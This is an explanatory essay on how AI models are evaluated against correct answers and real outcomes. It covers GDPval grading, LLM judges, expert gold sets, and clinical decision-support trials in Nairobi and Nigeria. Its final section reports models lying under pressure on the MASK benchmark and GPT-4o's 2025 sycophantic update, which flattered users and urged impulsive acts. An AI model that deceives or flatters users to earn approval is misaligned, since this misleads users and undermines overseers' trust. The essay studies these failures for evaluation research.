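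Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and a deliverable, which is the finished work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) mentions a legal brief, an engineering blueprint and a nursing care plan. Each task went through five human reviews on average. The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks, which would take a professional about seven hours each.

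To grade a task, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and the files, ranks two or more unlabelled deliverables, and explains the ranking. A grader's first comparison on a task took 109 minutes on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders may sometimes have guessed which deliverable came from a model, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally named itself.

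### Agreement and standings

Patwardhan and colleagues score each comparison 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the person's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so it is 0.5 when one grader has a preference and the other calls a tie. Average agreement between graders was 70.8%.

Graders who chose at random would agree about half the time, so the agreement is equivalent to a kappa of only about 0.4. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and alpha less suitable here because the scores are ordered, but both have versions for ordered scores.

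They also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which they don't regard as a full substitute for the professionals. It agreed with them 65.7% of the time, and less often when grading OpenAI's stronger models, which would be consistent with a bias towards output like its own. The professionals agreed with one another most about weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a person's, so individual verdicts may become less consistent as models improve.

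In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with human work. Aigazine repeats OpenAI's later figures of 38.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 74.1% for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI has since moved to GDPval v2, an internal test with longer projects, whose results outsiders can't easily check. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads the models tested and is 6.2 percentage points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, Artificial Analysis runs its own leaderboard on the 220 public tasks, which compares models' deliverables with one another and uses human work to anchor the scale.

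Scores are far lower on a test that leaves more of the job to the model. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that on GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026, the best model completed 12% of the work and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In one finance task, the model has to find the facts about a mock company purchase in about 2,000 files. GDPval's requests point the model to what it needs, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened those requests to 42% of their original length. The two tests use different tasks and scoring, so the 12% on GDPx doesn't contradict the 74.1% on GDPval. But a grader can prefer a model's deliverable to a person's even when the model's isn't good enough to use.

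### Preferences checked by preferences

The 2025 results show that the model with the highest win rate may not be the most accurate. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win rate and stood out for its layout. GPT-5 stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly, but it lost mainly because of formatting errors. Someone who cared most about correct totals might have done better with GPT-5. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a long prompt that dealt mostly with formatting, its win rate rose by 5 points.

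Formatting matters in a presentation to a board, but a preference for polish becomes a problem when it shapes both the training and the test. If developers train a model on people's preferences and its documents come to look better while their totals stay wrong, both its reward and its win rate may rise. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, gold labels showed that approval had risen but correctness had not. GDPval has no such labels. It compares the model's work with a human deliverable, which is not an answer key and may contain mistakes.

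GDPval's graders are probably much better judges than ordinary raters, because they do the job for a living, have the files, and spend well over an hour on a comparison. Wen and colleagues' readers had three minutes. GDPval's graders also cite invented data and miscalculations in their written reasons, so they do catch some errors. But experience alone isn't enough, since length swayed the lawyers in JudgmentBench, though they also worked much faster than GDPval's graders.

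Nobody knows how many errors the graders miss. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to re-examine the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a person's work. About 29% of the new ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic" (about 3% were "catastrophic"). In another 23%, the professionals judged GPT-5's work to be better than the person's, and in most of the rest they judged it acceptable but weaker. Because this review covered only losses, it would not have found any serious error that a grader had overlooked when declaring GPT-5 the winner.

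The same gap affects the estimate of how much time GPT-5 saves. A professional needs 404 minutes for an average task. GPT-5 needs about 4.5, and reviewing its work takes 109. GPT-5's work was better than the person's 39% of the time, so Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the professional has to redo the other 61%:

404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 1.12

On these figures, the work goes 1.12 times as fast. But the formula counts all 39 accepted deliverables in every 100 as time saved, even if 5 of them have a wrong total. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes.

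Planted errors would show how good these graders are, as they would for the lawyers in JudgmentBench. Researchers could change one formula in a finished workbook so that the final figure is wrong. Half the graders would compare the correct version with a rival deliverable, and the other half would compare the altered version with the same rival. If the altered workbooks won almost as often as the correct ones, the graders would be missing the errors or ignoring them.

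A later audit would test whether graders catch the errors that models make on their own. Accountants could recalculate every figure in a random sample of winning deliverables, or compare a sales forecast with actual sales after the year has ended. A test could also fail any work that contains a serious error. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal test, Harvey LAB-AA, that gives a zero on its main measure to any submission with a material factual error, though the grader still has to notice the error.

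### When a question has an answer to calculate

Some of an analyst's work has results that can be checked. One task in AA-AnalystAgent, a test by Artificial Analysis, is to calculate California Medicaid's spending on medical transport from the programme's expenditure reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the test's questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK.

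Longer answers usually need a judge, and early comparisons of model judges with specialists had no answer key. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, wrote 25 questions for dietitians and 25 for clinical psychologists. Ten specialists in each field and a model judge chose the better of two answers to each question. The judge agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences 68% of the time and with the psychologists' 64%. These rates are close to the 65.7% for GDPval's automated grader and, like that figure, don't show whether the specialist or the model is right when they disagree.

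Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, therefore asked financial professionals to write questions with definite answers. Their test, BFF-Bench, contains 80 two-part conversations, or 160 questions. In one, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 after one year and $9,000 after two. The task is to work out how the lease affects her accounts for 2023.

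Accounting rules let a business spread the total cost of leasing a low-value item evenly over the lease. The total here is $21,000, or $10,500 a year. Nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense for that year is $7,875. Abigail has paid only $3,000, so her accounts must also show the $4,875 she owes. An answer that records $3,000 as the expense is wrong, even if it is clearly written and neatly laid out.

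Krumdick and colleagues collected six models' answers to these questions and to 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test. Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers against an expert's reference answer, counting an answer as wrong if it contained any mistake. Even so, all three agreed on only 54% of the answers. The researchers left out the 14% on which the markers reached no clear verdict, which made the remaining labels more reliable but the judges' test easier.

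Five of the models then acted as judges. In the pairwise task, a judge had to pick the correct answer from one correct and one incorrect answer. It had either no reference answer, its own answer as the reference, or the expert's. Because the judges had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could separate those each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how well three of the judges agreed with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

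| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, the judges were fairly reliable on questions they could answer and poor on the others. Phi 4 did no better than chance on the questions it had got wrong. The questions a judge got wrong were probably harder in general, but difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because giving GPT-4o the expert's answer raised its kappa on the questions it had got wrong from 0.30 to 0.83. GPT-4o answered only 68.1% of BFF-Bench correctly, so without references its verdicts would be doubtful on about a third of the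 questions.

A judge that uses its own wrong answer as a reference may reject correct answers that differ from it and accept wrong ones that repeat its mistake. The judges also accepted wrong answers more often when they had written them. When Krumdick and colleagues deliberately altered the experts' references to make them wrong, the average judge's kappa fell to 0.21, below the 0.46 it reached with no reference. Faulty references also occur in practice. MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and 15 of the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues checked had a wrong result or faulty reasoning.

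A model can write the reference answer, as long as someone has checked it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, judges reached an average kappa of 0.61 when given its verified answers, compared with 0.69 when given the experts' references. A finance team could therefore have a model draft the answer key and have its experts check it.

Krumdick and colleagues also had reward models pick the correct answer. Some did no better than formulas that count the words an answer shares with the expert's answer, which the reward models weren't given. But a reward model in training often has no reference answer either, much as the reward models in Wen and colleagues' reading test had no passage.

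These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would answer more of the questions correctly. But the questions left in the "wrong" rows would be the hardest ones, where people also have trouble noticing mistakes. HealthBench's judge works from physicians' criteria, so its task is more like judging with a reference, though the criteria can also be wrong.

### Building a gold set for a judge

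Nobody can write a single reference answer for an investment recommendation. Developers can instead have experts label a set of outputs, called a gold set, and adjust a model judge until its labels match theirs. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe how Forum AI, which builds such judges, does this. They see finance as a future use but have tested the method on news answers, where the judge assesses political neutrality and the quality of cited sources.

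The work begins with writing a guideline. Senior experts assess the same outputs and explain their reasoning in interviews, which a small team turns into written standards with a rating scale. The team tests the draft standards on examples and revises them until outside experts apply them consistently. Before joining a panel, each expert goes through a calibration round with some already scored cases and some ambiguous ones.

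Experts who mostly weren't involved in developing the standards then label a fresh set of outputs without seeing one another's labels. The team measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and aims for at least 0.67. If agreement is lower, senior experts look at where the labels differ and rewrite the unclear parts of the guideline. A senior expert reviews and decides each remaining dispute. If it seems that reasonable experts could disagree, a larger group considers the dispute and votes if necessary.

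The engineers adjust the judge only after this. They compare its labels with the gold set, change the judge where agreement is lowest, and repeat. The standards stay fixed during this stage, so nobody can improve the judge's score by changing what the labels mean. A final test uses outputs the engineers held back.

On the held-back outputs, two experts reached an alpha of 0.83 for the type of source, 0.72 for neutrality and 0.65, just below the target, for the direction of any political lean. The judge's F1 against the adjudicated labels was 0.81, 0.86 and 0.79, respectively. Its scores for the overall quality of an answer's sources had a correlation of only 0.37 with the experts' scores.

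Experts' time is the main expense, so developers also have to decide which outputs deserve more labels. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, distinguishes two sources of a judge's uncertainty. The experts may disagree with each other, which more labels won't resolve, or the judge may have too little information about the experts' views, in which case more labels will help.

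Lail's method counts the judge's prediction as a set number of expert labels and adds the real labels to them. Suppose the prediction counts as five labels, and the judge predicts that 80% of experts would call a memo sound. Three experts read the memo, and one calls it sound. The new estimate is (5 × 0.8 + 1) / (5 + 3), or 62.5%. Many more labels would make the estimate precise, but it might settle at 60%, with the profession still divided over the memo.

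In a test on 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 labels each, Lail sent a tenth of the pairs for more labelling. Choosing the pairs where the judge had the most uncertainty from lack of knowledge removed 83% more error than choosing those with the most total uncertainty. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did about as well. The labels came from crowdworkers, so the method still needs a test on professional work.

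Asking the judge how sure it was didn't help. In another of Lail's experiments, a judge predicted the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information, and 15 when the description was detailed and its predictions were almost perfect.

### When agreement brings accuracy

A guideline makes experts more accurate when it sends them to evidence outside their own opinions. If two accountants disagree about a lease because one forgot that it began in April, telling them to count the months from the contract will correct the mistake, and they will agree because both have the right figure.

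Other instructions set a convention. Forum AI's guideline sorts sources into six types, including scholarly work, journalism and think tanks. A rule for classifying a think tank's research paper would make the labels more consistent, which is useful for comparing models, but it wouldn't show whether the paper is reliable.

Goldfarb and colleagues' comparison of AI judges with and without expert guidance has this problem. Their guided judge identified bad sources with a kappa of 0.79, while two AI coding agents that wrote their own standards scored 0.03 and 0.30. But the experts counted any commercial, informal or state-controlled source as bad, and only the guided judge was given that definition. Its higher score shows that it learned the experts' standard, but doesn't show whether that standard identifies unreliable sources. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that expert consensus isn't the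 same as truth and that another panel might have produced different labels.

A mistaken guideline can raise agreement while lowering accuracy. For example, two accountants might each mark 80 of 100 lease calculations correctly, with independent errors, and agree on 68. If a new guideline raised their accuracy to 95% on 80 of the calculations but misstated the rule for the other 20, both would mark those 20 wrongly. They would then agree on about 92 calculations, but each would mark only 76 correctly. A judge that matched their labels perfectly would repeat all 20 mistakes.

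This is a risk wherever developers treat human judgment as the target. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) present a model that Thomson Reuters built for law, tax and journalism. One of their aims was to make automated tests "as closely aligned with human judgements as possible". For a tax calculation, that aim is right only if the people judging it have calculated correctly.

Developers can check whether a calibration round improves experts' accuracy by mixing in calculations with independently verified answers, without telling the experts which ones they are. If agreement rises after the round but accuracy on those items doesn't, the experts have only learned to agree. This check works for the figures in an investment memo, but the recommendation may have no verified answer until the investment has made or lost money.

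## From correct answers to patients' outcomes

Outcomes such as an investment's eventual return or a patient's recovery can test whether advice that experts call correct helps anyone. But a correct answer first has to reach the person who needs it, and language models have had trouble with even that step.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to respond to medical scenarios as if they had the symptoms at home. Participants chose a course of action on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they based that choice on.

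Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until all three agreed on the right course of action. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and their combined lists became the answer key. Every doctor could see the same written facts, so the labels are a fairly firm record of expert opinion. But revising a scenario until doctors agree makes it clearer than many real cases.

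The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. The control group mostly used a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
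| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named a relevant condition when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer named a relevant condition | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The control group was better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of people using models. That puts its success rate at no more than about 48%. People using models chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. Choosing at random would have been right 20% of the time.

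The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses did not lower the score. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that named more had more chances to match. But the question about the course of action allowed only one answer, and GPT-4o and Command R+ still did significantly better on it alone than with people.

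In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out facts the model needed, and only 7 of those users mentioned further symptoms later. Information was also lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 38.7% were right, only slightly more than among the models' suggestions.

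Small differences in wording could also change the advice substantially. In a scenario about bleeding around the brain, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o advised one participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Exam scores did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical licensing questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When GPT-4o played the patient, it chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, and its results were only weakly related to those of real people. HealthBench would probably miss the same problem, since its conversations are written before the model replies.

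Participants who used GPT-4o named fewer relevant conditions than the control group and were no better at choosing a course of action, yet they were more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes. Newer models may ask better questions, but showing this would require a similar test with people using them.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model to check the work of its clinicians, who know better than patients which symptoms matter. Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who see patients on their own after three years of study and a one-year internship. While an officer fills in the patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends it to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can disregard the advice.

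Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared nearly 40,000 patient visits across 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given the tool to half the officers in each clinic, and when the study began, 57 officers had it and 49 did not. During the first month, officers often ignored red alerts. Penda then coached them and showed each officer how often their visits ended with an unresolved red alert and how that compared with their colleagues' rates.

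To measure errors, 108 physicians read a random sample of 5,666 records without knowing which officers had the tool, or that the study was about one. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the period after the first month. Its error rates are calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error, both reported by Korom and colleagues.

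| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with the tool | Relative reduction | Kappa between physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% | 0.26 |
| Tests ordered | 35% | 31% | 10.3% | 0.29 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% | 0.23 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% | 0.22 |

The physicians often disagreed, as the low kappas show, but random disagreement can't explain the improvement. The physicians didn't know who had the tool, so their errors would tend to obscure a real difference between the groups rather than create a false one.

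A shared preference for fuller notes is a more serious concern. By the end of the study, officers with the tool wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others. The physicians saw only the record, so an officer who asked the right question but didn't write down the answer could appear to have made an error. Some of the reduction in errors may come from better notes about the same care. But the physicians also judged that officers with the tool prescribed fewer wrong medicines, which is harder to attribute to fuller notes alone.

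The reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the records and 12.7% when physicians did. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. The officers had been revising their notes to meet one OpenAI model's criteria, so another might well rate them favourably. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

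### Why the patients reported no clear difference

Penda's staff telephoned patients eight days after their visits, but about 61% did not answer. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients seen by officers with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of patients seen by officers without it. A difference that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

Most patients recover from a cold or a mild infection whatever the officer prescribes. The physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only about 4% of the patients who answered a call after eight days were still unwell. Most of these errors therefore can't have kept patients ill that long. Some may have done harm that the call would miss, for example by leaving high blood pressure untreated.

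A real benefit would also have been hard to detect. The tool prevented about 7 treatment errors per 100 visits. Suppose one in 20 of these errors keeps a patient from recovering by the eighth day. Preventing the errors would then lower the share of patients still unwell that day by 0.36 percentage points, from 4.3% to about 3.9%. A study would need about 48,000 answered calls in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Korom and colleagues had fewer than 8,000 in each.

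### The randomized trial of 2026

A later trial of AI Consult used patients' outcomes as its main measure and followed up nearly all the patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which officers had used the tool telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days.

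The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment could count as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Two physicians reviewed each reported event, and a third decided when they disagreed. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

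After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate changed direction, and the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This was probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients were in the AI group, while at another, 585 of 675 were in the control group.

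An invented example shows how this can happen. At a clinic with sicker patients, treatment fails for 30 of 1,000 patients with the tool (3%) and 10 of 250 without it (4%). At a second clinic, it fails for 2 of 250 with the tool (0.8%) and 12 of 1,000 without it (1.2%). Patients treated with the tool do better at each clinic, but when the clinics are combined, treatment fails for 2.6% of patients with the tool and 1.8% without it.

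The adjusted estimate is about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range runs from 13 fewer to 1 more, so the trial did not establish a benefit or rule out a modest one. Agweyu and colleagues had planned for enough patients to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, but few changes to primary care could be expected to halve treatment failure. At Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, 5 fewer failures per 1,000 would still mean 2,000 fewer a year.

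Experts' ratings again improved more clearly than outcomes. In 2,000 records, with the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, where correct treatment sometimes meant no antibiotics. That comparison included only 315 patients, too few to show that prescribing got worse. In a later analysis of all patients, antibiotics cost about 15 cents less per patient with the tool, while running the model cost 4 cents.

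The officers often didn't follow the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. A tool can't help much when officers don't follow good advice, but Agweyu and colleagues deliberately tested this one as officers would use it in practice. They also note that Penda already audited its care regularly, which left less room for improvement than at many other clinics.

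Sometimes the advice itself is harmful. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from Penda's clinics between July and September 2024, when an earlier version of the tool was in use. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those visits the harmful recommendations ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, the tool's advice fully removed a risk that had been in the officer's original notes.

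Penda's own staff had audited 100 visits with the earlier version and judged none of the advice unsafe. If 7.8% of it had been harmful by their standard, they would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding none. The tool may have changed between the two reviews, but the two groups of reviewers probably also judged harm differently.

### Reading the notes or seeing the patient

A study in Nigeria helps distinguish better notes from better care. In January 2026, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues released *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. Health workers at two clinics drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model, and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinics examined and treated the same patients, and assessed the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced. University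 physicians judged a subset of the cases from the notes alone.

The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for more than half the patients. The university physicians also preferred the revised plans. But Abaluck and colleagues report that the physicians who had seen the patients found little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The feedback led health workers to order fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, without a significant rise in the number of cases detected.

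The physicians at the clinics had better evidence than the university reviewers because they could examine the patient and notice what the health worker had left out. Their judgment is still an opinion, and two clinics are a small sample, but the contrast is good reason to suspect that reviewers who work only from notes, including those in Kenya, overestimate the improvement in care.

### Outcomes as gold labels

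Patient outcomes are valuable measures because they don't depend on a rater's taste. A well-written note may impress the physician who reads it without helping the patient. Death and hospital admission are especially hard to dispute. Treatment failure in the Kenyan trial depended more on opinion, because it included missed diagnoses and inappropriate prescriptions, which physicians had to judge.

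Outcomes that patients report can also reflect their preferences. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients given an inappropriate medicine later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic may be satisfied with one even if they don't need it. The two groups may also have had different illnesses. Still, a developer who treated fewer outside visits as proof of better care could reward needless prescriptions.

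The most serious outcomes are so rare that chance can obscure a difference between groups. In the trial, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between measures close to the model's work, which are easier to attribute to the model, and mortality, which matters more but has many other causes. A patient may do badly even after good advice because they can't afford the right medicine or stop taking it too soon, just as a good legal brief may lose in court.

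Missing patients can also bias the comparison. Suppose that, among patients in the 2025 study who didn't answer the telephone, 5% of the AI group and 4% of the other group were still unwell. The overall rates would then be 4.5% with the tool and 4.1% without it, whereas among patients who did answer, the rate was lower with the tool. The 2026 trial lost track of only about 1% of its patients, so this bias is much less of a concern there.

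Some benefits appear too late for a short trial to measure. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a sign of a heart defect in an infant and credits AI Consult with helping her discover it. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. Without treatment, the child might have seemed well for another 14 days, and the trial's definition of failure would probably not have covered the harm.

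Njeri believes she would otherwise have sent the child home, but nobody can check this. The same problem arises with a young adult with chest pain who died after a visit in the 2025 study. AI Consult was running silently for comparison and had raised several red alerts, but the officer didn't have access to it. Reviewers thought the death might have been preventable, but they couldn't know whether the officer would have acted on a visible alert or whether acting would have saved the patient.

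Random assignment creates similar groups of patients, one receiving care with the tool and one without. This provides the missing comparison for groups but not for any single patient, so a large enough trial could show that AI Consult prevents deaths without showing which of its alerts were right.

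## What a correctness score says about alignment

A correctness score covers only questions that somebody can already answer. Alignment is broader. It concerns whether the model acts as the people who build and use it intend, including when they can't check its work. A high correctness score is therefore not enough to show that a model is aligned. Researchers and companies have found that a model that knows the facts doesn't always state them, follow its instructions, or do as well on questions without an answer key.

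### Knowing the answer and stating it

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures what a model believes separately from what it says. It defines a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards another. It defines lying as contradicting that belief to get someone to accept the false statement.

Each item in MASK has a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, a verified answer (it was 11.4%), and a human-written "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to say something false. The model responds to the pressure prompt once. The researchers also ask it the plain question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, ask two related questions. If its answers to these questions conflict, they record that the model has no belief. A model judge reduces each response to a short answer, "above"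 or "not above" in the poverty example, and a program compares the results.

| Belief (neutral question) | Statement under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

Most knowledge tests use neutral questions, so the first two rows would both get full marks and be indistinguishable. In the last row, a grader who saw only the statement would mark it correct, even though the model had said the opposite of what it believed.

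Under pressure, Grok 2 lied on 63% of the items, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Ren and colleagues also found that, across 27 models, those trained with more computing tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Part of that second correlation may come from the scoring. The honesty score is the share of items on which the model doesn't lie, and a model can't lie on an item where it has no consistent belief. Larger models had consistent beliefs more often, so they could lie on more items. Suppose two models each lie on 40% of the items where they have a belief. If the smaller one has beliefs on half the items and the larger one on 90%, they will score 80% and 64% despite being equally prone to lie.

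Scores have risen a great deal since. By October 2026, the highest score on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK* was 96.28%, and Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning had 95.33%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning had 72.27%, close to its original result. But Llama 3.1 405B scored 61.4% on the leaderboard's private questions and 72% in the original study, so figures from the two sources aren't interchangeable. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's tests, reports scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

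The score counts dodging a question as not lying, so a model that dodged every question would score 100%. A score of 96% therefore doesn't mean that the model told the truth 96% of the time. Scale Labs puts evasive answers and missing beliefs at roughly 25–35% of responses. If that range applies to the top model, it stated its belief on only about 61–71% of the items. Refusing to write a false press release also counts as dodging, though it is often the right thing to do.

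MASK's definition of a lie is also open to dispute. Some prompts explicitly ask for the falsehood, including about half of those that request disinformation, and the researchers assume the intent to mislead from the scenario instead of testing for it. A model that drafts a dishonest grant application on request may be obeying its user too readily, which is a different fault from deceiving that user. But more than a quarter of the private items give the model facts in confidence and encourage it to tell the user something else, and in those cases the user is the one deceived. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether its statement had been true. Its answers matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of the clear cases.

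MASK covers only false statements, so a model that misleads by leaving something out can still get a perfect score. It also doesn't measure whether a model's confidence is justified, which can get worse while accuracy improves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is more accurate overall than Claude Opus 4.8 but invents facts slightly more often, and that it confidently stated a surprising number of answers it was unsure about.

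Those results are compatible if the newer model declines fewer questions. For example, one model might get 60 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong and say "I don't know" to 30, while another gets 70 right and 14 wrong and declines 16. The second model is more accurate by the usual score, but it also makes more false claims. Which model is better to rely on depends on how easily its users can spot the false claims.

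Accuracy contributes to honesty in practice, since nobody can rely on sincere statements from a model that is usually mistaken. But accuracy isn't evidence of sincerity. Instructing Llama 2 7B to be honest raised its honesty score by 12.2%, presumably without teaching it any facts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

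OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

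The checks before release mostly looked good. OpenAI ran its standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. It then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that work part of the release process.

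OpenAI followed favourable numbers despite a few testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The user trial was a weaker check than it appeared. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had just added the thumbs ratings to the training reward. A model that had learned to earn approval would be expected to do well in a trial that measured approval. The mathematics and coding tests didn't have this fault, but they didn't measure whether the model flattered users. A model that solves equations correctly can still praise a user's plan to quit their job that afternoon.

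OpenAI is describing its own mistake, and it gives no scores. It says only that the thumbs signal "likely" amplified the shift, so its account doesn't establish how much of the change the signal caused. But a company has little reason to invent an admission that its tests looked good, and that admission is enough to show that a model can do well on such tests and still behave badly.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

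OpenAI promised in 2025 to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good. In September 2026, it blocked the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on those grounds.

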